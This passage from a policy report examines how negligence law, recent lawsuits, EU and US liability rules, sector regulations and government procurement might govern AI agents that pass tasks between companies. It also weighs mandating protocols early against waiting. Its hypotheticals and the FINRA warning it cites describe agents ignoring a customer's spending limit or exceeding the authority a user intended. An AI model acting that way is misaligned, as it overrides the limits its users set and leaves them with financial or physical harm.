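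The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers, including about its security practices. The commission could treat it as deception if a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its agents' records when no auditor had, though the company could avoid this risk by promising less.

### What negligence law expects

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody suffers harm as a result. Courts look at what other companies in the same business do, so a widely used protocol can affect a case even if no regulation mentions it. If most repair firms' agents confirmed any order to cut off heating before acting on it, a firm whose agent didn't would have trouble defending itself after a tenant fell ill.

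The opposite argument, that nobody else took the precaution either, is weaker than it sounds. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, which could have let the crews hear forecasts and take shelter, as other tugs did. The owners pointed out that few companies supplied tugs with radios.

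Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners liable in 1932 for not providing working radios, which were cheap and reliable enough. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts have the final say on what care requires. Strictly, the case concerned the tugs' seaworthiness, but American courts have followed its reasoning on custom in negligence cases ever since.

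Hand later suggested that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose one in 2,000 repair orders wrongly cuts off someone's heating and each mistake does $4,000 of harm. The expected harm is $2 per order. If asking the landlord to confirm costs 50 cents, skipping the question looks negligent even if every repair firm skips it. Courts seldom have figures this exact, but they weigh the same factors.

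Negligence law can apply to handoffs between companies because the tenant doesn't need a contract with any of them. It would probably help Dana's company less, since American courts often refuse negligence claims between businesses for purely financial losses and leave them to contract law. The company's contract case may also be weak, because in nearly every US state two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed it.

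Courts also act slowly, and each decision directly binds only the parties. If a court ruled that a company had been careless in losing a limit set by a customer, insurers and lawyers could still advise other companies to pass such limits on properly. The ruling would not specify which protocol to use.

### Recent cases and laws about agents

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shops for customers. According to National Law Review, Amazon complained that the agent didn't properly identify itself. In March 2026 a federal judge found that Amazon was likely to win and ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts, but an appeals court paused the order. The agent had the customers' permission to log in but not Amazon's, so the case could affect whether a website must accept an agent that a customer has validly authorized. It doesn't concern an agent that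 ignored its customer's instructions.

Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The travel firm, for instance, couldn't blame its booking agent, but it could still argue that it never received the $800 limit. The law therefore makes a good record of the handoff more valuable to both sides.

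New EU liability rules count software as a product and cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the maker refuses. The rules cover injuries and damaged property, so they could help the tenants without heating, but they don't cover a business that paid $350 too much for a trip.

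### Older rules that already bind agents

Some sector rules regulate payments, orders or data regardless of who or what handles them, so they apply to agents. None of the sector rules in the table names an agent protocol.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Brokers with direct access to an exchange | Block orders that exceed preset financial limits before they reach the exchange |
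| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Brokers and exchanges | Report the path of each order, including when one firm sends it to another |
| EU rules on payment approval | Banks and payment firms | Tie a customer's approval of an online payment to the exact amount and payee |
| US health privacy rules | Companies that handle patient data for hospitals | Make their subcontractors accept the same restrictions on the data |

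The market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, makes a spending limit a legal requirement and requires the broker to control the check itself. The rule didn't prevent Knight Capital's losses in August 2012, when the firm's faulty trading software sent out millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate and fined it $12 million. Knight's limits didn't stop the orders because the firm hadn't connected them to the system that sent the orders.

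The Consolidated Audit Trail is the closest existing equivalent to a compulsory handoff record. When one broker sends an order to another, both report it with identifiers that let regulators connect the two reports. The SEC ordered the system in 2012, after regulators took a long time to piece together the 2010 "flash crash" from separate records. Brokers only began reporting to it in 2020, and it costs well over $100 million a year to run. The system shows that regulators can make competing firms produce matching records, at least in an industry where every firm already needs a licence.

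European payment rules would have dealt with part of Dana's problem. If a customer approves an online payment of $800, the approval code works only for that amount and that payee. However, the rules generally treat charges that a seller starts from a stored card differently, and the travel firm charged Dana's company that way.

American rules on bank transfers protect consumers less. A customer who gives someone else her debit card usually bears the loss if that person spends more than she allowed, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting the person's payments. The rule was written with relatives and colleagues in mind. If a court applied it to an AI agent, the bank would not have to refund a customer whose agent ignored her private instruction to spend no more than $800.

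Health privacy law passes restrictions down a chain through contracts. If a hospital lets a billing company use patient records only for billing, the company must hold its subcontractors to the same restriction. This resembles the rule that an agent can't pass on more authority than it holds. But a contract two companies signed in advance doesn't specify what the receiving agent may do with a particular request. National Law Review also raises the question of who should document a disclosure when an agent gathers a patient's data from several systems, which existing rules left to people.

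Financial regulators have started to discuss agents directly. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in December 2025 that agents might exceed the authority a user intended and that their actions could be hard to audit. Its report created no new requirements, but brokers already have a duty to supervise their business, and they probably could not do so without some record of what their agents did.

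### What government buyers ask for

The US government could also use its role as a customer to require a protocol, as the VA did for scanners and as Medicare in effect did for record systems. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to avoid depending on one AI vendor and to ask for interoperability and portable data in their contracts. This guidance favours open protocols in general, but the office did not name a specific one.

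U.S. federal rules require logs to be kept longer than the AI Act does. A 2021 memo told agencies to keep most system logs for 12 months in searchable form and another 18 months in storage. The memo was a response to cyberattacks, so the logs it lists mostly record who entered a system and what the system did. They don't have to record what limits a person set for an agent.

According to National Law Review, private and public buyers increasingly ask bidders to support MCP, mainly to avoid getting locked into one vendor. That requirement wouldn't have protected Dana, because a product can support MCP without carrying a spending limit. An agency that wanted safer handoffs would have to write the protection into the contract, for example by requiring every agent to refuse payments above the signed limit. The government often requires contractors to put its terms into their subcontracts, so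 this clause could also bind the other companies that handle a task, but only on work the government pays for.

### The case for acting early

Companies are already building agents in unsafe ways, and each new one makes it harder to change later. Fisher and Galluzzo describe developers who give agents people's passwords or permanent access keys because that is the fastest way to get something working. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose sign-in standard FHIR apps use, told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. In a survey by Gravitee that National Law Review cites, only 14.4% of organisations said their agents go live with full security approval. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it has an interest in the result.

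The history of older protocols supports this concern. HL7 version 2 spread with loose rules, and nobody has managed to replace it with something stricter. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still didn't use encryption by default, 17 years after the internet's standards body published HTTPS. MCP has spread much faster, often with flawed authorisation.

### The case for waiting

A government that names a protocol too soon may force companies to keep using a poor design. For example, a 2015 mandate to use FHIR would have required a release that HL7 soon replaced twice. MCP changes even faster. If a regulator had issued a rule in June 2026 requiring logs based on MCP's sessions, it would have had to start revising the rule a month later, when the protocol dropped sessions.

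The AI Act shows that legislators can also set a deadline before anyone knows how to comply. The Act became law in 2024 with duties due to start in August 2026, but the standards bodies missed their deadline for the technical details. According to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*, the Commission then proposed to start the duties only when standards and other support were available. The EU instead settled on fixed dates, which for hiring and credit systems were 16 months later than planned. Companies that had waited were better off than those that had spent money preparing for the original date.

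These two arguments apply best to different parts of a protocol. Short-lived, narrow access tokens are mature enough to require now. NIST lists published standards that already support them, and the tokens would remain useful whichever agent protocol is widely adopted. Formats for passing a person's wishes through three companies are much less settled. Poppy and PACT were announced only in October, and the IETF's drafts are still changing, so regulators have good reason to wait before choosing one.

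Regulators could also require a result without naming a protocol. The European payment rules require each approval to be tied to the amount and the payee, but let banks choose the technology. That requirement is specific enough to test, unlike the proposed American duty to use "prevailing" encryption, which record vendors complained about. For agents, an equivalent rule might require payment firms to refuse any charge above a limit the customer has signed.

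Even that approach took about five years in Europe. Legislators passed the main payments law in 2015, the detailed rules applied from September 2019, and regulators gave online shops until the end of 2020 to get ready. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the checks may not apply. International payments attract more fraud anyway, so the checks can't explain the whole difference.
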